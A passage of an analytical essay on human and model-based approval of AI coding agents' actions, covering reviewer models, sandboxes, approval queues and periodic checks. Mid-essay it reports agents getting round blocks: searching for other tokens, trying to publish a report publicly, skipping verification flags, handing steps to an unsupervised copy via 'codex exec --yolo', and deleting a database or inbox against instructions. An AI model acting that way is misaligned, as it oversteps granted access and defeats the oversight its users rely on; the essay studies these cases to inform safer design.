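| The observed effects as well | 7.8% | 1.0% |

All three rows use the same reviewer model. It could usually tell the dangerous command from its twin when it was given the observed effects, but without them it could prevent harm only by treating almost every command as suspicious. This is good evidence that a reviewer model needs the right information as well as steady attention.

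Caper can't rehearse every action. It can undo changes inside the sandbox but can't take back a message or reverse a change to an outside service, so Wu and colleagues turned off the network. The spending agent's billing query needs the network, so a rehearsal would show only where the query was going. A tool might also behave differently outside the sandbox. But rehearsing a command added only about half a second when the reviewer approved it.

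### Objections and replies

Most of the favourable figures come from companies that sell the agents, and OpenAI chose the synthetic requests it used to test its own reviewer. The independent tests produced less favourable results, but their designers chose difficult cases, and Wu and colleagues were also testing a competing system of their own. Nobody outside the two companies has measured how often either reviewer misses bad requests in ordinary use.

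A reviewer also can't stop actions that aren't sent to it. In OpenAI's illustration, 93% of the actions stay inside the sandbox and skip review. The sandbox limits what those actions can do, but it usually lets the agent change the user's project. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached it. If the analyst had already copied the contracts into the project folder, the agent could put the discounts in the report without asking for approval.

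OpenAI found in its own testing that reviewer models can be misled too. Unlike a fixed rule, a model may give a different answer depending on how an attacker words a request. Anthropic has therefore added a category of actions that its reviewer is supposed never to approve, even if the user asks, including sending code or secrets to outside parties. This is firmer than an ordinary instruction but weaker than a sandbox that blocks the connection, because a model still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

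Neither company calls its reviewer a guarantee. OpenAI (2026) says its reviewer should complement good sandbox design and monitoring, and internally the company combines it with network limits, written rules and activity logs. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It argues that auto mode doesn't need to be flawless to be safer than running agents with no checks.

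That argument is convincing for the many users who had already turned permission checks off. It is also fairly convincing for someone who approves actions out of habit, given how few planted commands the testers caught. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The best approver therefore depends on who would otherwise decide and what they know. In the spending example, a reviewer model could handle routine queries for team totals, since the analyst would probably approve them without reading them. A request to open the contracts should go to someone in finance who has time to consider it and knows what the supplier's contract forbids.

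## What approval queues do to autonomy

If finance reviews every request to open the contracts, the spending agent has to wait for an answer. Waiting causes little trouble with one agent and one request, but it can become a problem when a company sends many agents' requests to the same few people.

### How much time an approver has

Suppose an approver oversees N agents, each of which makes r requests an hour. She can spend at most this long on each request:

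> minutes per request = 60 / (N × r)

A reviewer overseeing five agents that each make 12 requests an hour has one minute per request, if she does nothing else. If a proper review takes two minutes, an hour's requests take two hours to review.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because an agent waiting for an answer usually sends no further requests. Suppose one approver handles five agents, each agent works for five minutes between requests, and each review takes two minutes. The approver can finish 30 reviews an hour, or six per agent, so each agent works for 30 minutes and waits for 30. Four agents are enough to fill the approver's time, so the fifth makes the others wait longer without increasing the total work done.

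People often decide on a request in less than two minutes. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took about 16 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the new interface, and participants working at those speeds still approved many of the bad requests. At 60 requests an hour, that comes to 16 or 33 minutes of reviewing. A full-time approver could manage this, but the analyst also has a report to write. One developer told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

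An agent that needs approval can continue only when somebody is there to give it. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests (proposed code changes for others to review). With manual approval, the agent would have stopped at its first approval request and waited until he woke up.

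An approver with too many requests therefore has to let the agents wait, review less carefully, or find a way to receive fewer requests.

### What people do under the pressure

Trębacz and colleagues describe three reactions among Codex users. Some switch to full access, which removes the sandbox. Some write rules that are far too broad, such as allowing every command that begins with "python". Others approve commands they don't fully understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise.

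One settings file always allowed the command "codex exec --yolo", which starts another copy of Codex with the sandbox and approvals turned off. A supervised agent could therefore hand any step that might be blocked to an unsupervised one.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. Some of those users may be working inside a virtual machine with nothing valuable in it, where turning the checks off is fairly reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

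The Nuro engineer found a more careful way around the prompts before auto mode existed. Nuro considered skipping permissions too dangerous, but its engineers hated watching for prompts. He built a tool that sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Vorwerck doesn't report how often the small model was wrong.

Others stop reading when a deadline is close. A developer with three hours left to deliver told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." He would test the result and ship it if it worked. Such a test might catch a bug in the code, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the agent had sent a secret to an outside service.

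An agent that officially needs human approval can have much more autonomy than its settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if the approvals are a formality, the agent should count as one that acts without them. A company could check by looking at how long approvers take, how often they reject or edit requests, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Response times are useful because some are too short for a real review, such as two seconds for a 40-line script.

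A very strict policy can leave an agent freer than a moderate one would. If Codex asked the analyst about every file it read, she might soon switch it to full access, and then it would no longer ask about the contracts either. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this argument for their reviewer models, which they have an interest in promoting, but it supports a better sandbox just as well.

### What blocked agents do

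An agent that can't get what it needs may look for a way around the restriction. After an authentication error, one agent searched configuration files for other tokens "rather than asking for permission", according to Anthropic. In another incident, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. When a third agent's command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped verification.

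These agents had run into errors and weren't waiting for a slow approver. Anthropic chose the incidents to illustrate what its reviewer blocks, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. But a refusal, like an error, can leave an agent unable to finish its task the way it planned. An approver who clears her queue by quickly refusing anything complicated may lead some agents to look for another way.

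One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was debugging with Codex and refused several of its requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but he couldn't tell whether it was still complying with his refusals.

Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, an approver could tell an agent not to attempt anything that needs a password, instead of only refusing to let it read the password file. This would save time because the approver wouldn't have to reject each variation separately, but the software would have to recognise the variations, which is harder than blocking one file.

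### Fewer requests do not always mean less work

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers two ways to measure how much an agent depends on approvals. The first counts the human interventions on the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it can complete within a fixed number of interventions, k:

> TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions each / all tasks

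TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent can finish within its security policy without asking anyone. If two agents complete the same tasks, the one that needs fewer approvals scores better. Both measures are calculated as if the person would approve the requests, so they don't show how well that person reviews them.

Counting requests also gives an easy request the same weight as a hard one. Suppose an approver gets 60 requests in an hour, of which 50 take ten seconds each and ten take five minutes each. She needs about 58 minutes to review them. If the company removes the 50 easy ones, the number of requests falls by 83%, but her work falls by only 14%, and all her remaining requests are hard.

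Yan found that rules users wrote in advance reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent, once the time spent writing the rules was included.

Removing the easy requests may still be worthwhile, because they interrupt the approver 50 times and probably teach her to click without reading. But removing them will save less than 83% of her time.

### Widening the sandbox

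Trębacz and colleagues report that many of the requests Codex users must answer are for ordinary network calls and simple Python scripts. If the sandbox permitted the harmless ones, nobody would need to approve them. For example, the company could let the spending agent reach the site where it downloads charting software. If requests to reach that site made up half of every agent's requests, the approver of five agents would have two minutes for each of the others instead of one.

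This works best for actions that are harmless however the agent uses them, because nobody will review the individual cases. Reading a public price list qualifies, but sending data to arbitrary websites doesn't, even if most of the data is public.

Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Giving the agent access to the network or the host machine also weakens the isolation. But one person can spend an hour on a sandbox setting that removes thousands of later approval prompts.

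In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent ran in an isolated environment. Some interviewees also paid less attention in that case. Paying less attention makes sense if the sandbox contains only test data, but it would be a mistake if the analyst had copied the supplier contracts into it.

### Asking at chosen points

Another option is to let the agent take several steps and then have the user check them together. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when these checks should happen. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel, filling shopping carts and editing images. When something went wrong, people usually confirmed there was an error, went through the steps from the beginning to find it, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work from there.

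Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if he had to check every step, he would rather do the task himself. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that places checks to minimise the task's total expected time, including any repairs.

A simplified calculation, which isn't their model, shows the trade-off. Let t be the minutes a check takes, p the chance that any one step goes wrong, and s the minutes it takes to redo a step. With k steps between checks, checking costs t/k minutes per step. An error spoils about k/2 further steps before anyone notices, which costs p × s × k/2 minutes per step. The total is lowest when

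> k = √(2t / (p × s))

If a check takes one minute, 4% of steps go wrong and each step takes 40 seconds to redo, the user should check about every nine steps. Over a 30-step task, that means three or four checks instead of 30.

Zhou and colleagues tested their own model with 48 people, who each supervised agents both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. This is good evidence against leaving all checking to the end, but weaker evidence for replacing individual approvals, because the experiment didn't compare intermediate checks with approval of every action.

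Periodic checks also depend on the agent being able to redo a bad step. If the agent sends the discounts to a competitor at step four, a check at step nine comes too late. Periodic checks are therefore better for finding mistakes in the work than for deciding whether to grant new capabilities. If a requested capability could do lasting harm, the request needs an answer before the agent uses the capability, even if no check is due.

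### Approving a plan and asking about departures

A user could also approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. Plans tend to leave out details such as access to billing records, but a plan could list the permissions it needs, and the software could limit the agent to those.

The analyst would answer one detailed request at the start, then a new one only when the agent wanted to depart from the plan. This seems close to what many developers want. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and asked why they stepped in while an agent was working. Of those who stepped in because agents changed more than requested, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the rest.

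Approving a plan up front would save less time on exploratory work. An agent investigating why costs rose can't know at the start which records it will need, and a plan that covers every possibility would grant too much access. For a monthly report that follows the same steps each time, one approval might be enough.

### Learning when a person wants to be asked

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that tries to learn how often its user wants to be consulted. Of the 21 experienced engineers they had surveyed, 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

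Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder. It then scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, how often the user has approved or denied similar actions, and how confident the model says it is. In the demonstration, the score determined what happened next:

| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Allows the action and lists it in the summary at the end |
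| 0.20 to 0.90 | Allows the action and flags it for inspection afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks |

Each answer from the user adjusts the weights. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file, while three denials on an important file make it more likely to ask. The user can also withdraw trust in one area and keep it in others.

Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig the history of an invented cautious developer and had it complete two small tasks that involved 11 file changes. Another model judged that four of the changes required a check-in. Hedwig asked six times and caught all four. Claude Code, given written instructions from the same developer, asked twice and missed two. (The count leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.) With an invented permissive developer, no check-ins were necessary, but Hedwig still asked four times,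 while Claude Code never did.

Hedwig's test was one run on two tasks without real users, so it shows only that the mechanism works as intended. Hedwig may still mistake habitual approval for a preference for fewer check-ins. In the test, it inferred that preference from a history with at least 90% approvals. Claude Code's users approve 97% of their prompts, often out of habit, so by that standard the average user would want fewer check-ins. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help it distinguish trust from fatigue, but nobody has tested whether it can.

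Hedwig's use of the model's own confidence is another weakness. In a separate exercise, training increased the weight Hedwig gave to that confidence for all three invented developers. An agent that is confidently wrong would then get past the user more easily.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to see how people's supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rises to over 40% as users gain experience, according to CFA UK's repost of the findings, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

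Experienced users also interrupt more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts part of the article, reports that people with about ten sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they switch from approving each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

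That is plausible, but the increase may be weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Someone who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. A turn with automatic approval may also last longer, giving her more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, an increase from 5% to 9% would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

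People also interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, while 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. About 40% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

The agent can share some of this work by stopping to ask when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions are probably a better use of the person's time than routine prompts, since they come up when the agent needs information. But an agent may not ask before a serious mistake, such as deleting the wrong database, because it may be confident that it is right.

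### Productivity claims

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This is a correlation, and people who adopt a new mode early may already be more productive or have more work that suits an agent. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the extra ones were as useful.

Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. These figures measure interruptions, and the gain in finished work seems to be much smaller. Even if auto mode caused the whole 25% increase, and every pull request took the same effort, users would previously have lost only about a fifth of their time to prompts and waiting.

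People can also misjudge how much an agent helps them. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with them. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown itself may no longer apply. Salerno and colleagues cite a more recent field study at Microsoft that found lasting increases in merged pull requests after developers adopted coding agents.

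More output can also create a queue for code review. Someone has to review the three pull requests that the Nuro engineer found in the morning. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. Half of all respondents said agents reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. If a company removes the permission prompts but has nobody to check the additional code, the bottleneck moves from the prompts to code review.

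### When waiting is worth it

Interrupting an agent works only if the person is fast enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a Cursor coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Someone watching would have had that long to notice the command, understand it and stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. An approval prompt enforced by the software would have held each deletion until she answered.

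Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the harm it could prevent and on the quality of the review. Let b be the chance that a request is bad, c the approver's catch rate, L the loss if a bad request goes through, and d the cost of the delay. Waiting pays off when

> b × c × L > d

Suppose one in 1,000 requests to change a live database would destroy data that takes 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes, to rebuild. If the approver catches 90% of these, each review saves 10.8 minutes on average, which is just enough to justify a ten-minute wait. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, each review saves 1.6 minutes. A slow approval by someone who doesn't read the request therefore delays the company's work and gives it little protection.

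Sometimes a short wait for a reviewer model is enough. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete other pods that were using hundreds of processors for training. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article still keep certain decisions for themselves, even though Anthropic chose them to promote auto mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers likewise wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive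 code.

Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees, perhaps as soon as late 2026, but wrote in April that agents did not yet deserve them. Even with those permissions, agents would have to wait for approval of some requests, because many companies require a second person to approve an employee's payment or change to a live system.

The agent can do some of its work while it waits. While finance considers the request to open the contracts, the spending agent could chart the server usage, draft the text and leave a space for the prices. This works as long as the rest of the report doesn't depend on the answer and the agent doesn't fill the space with a guess. The agent could also put all its questions about the contracts into one request, so finance would have to review them only once.
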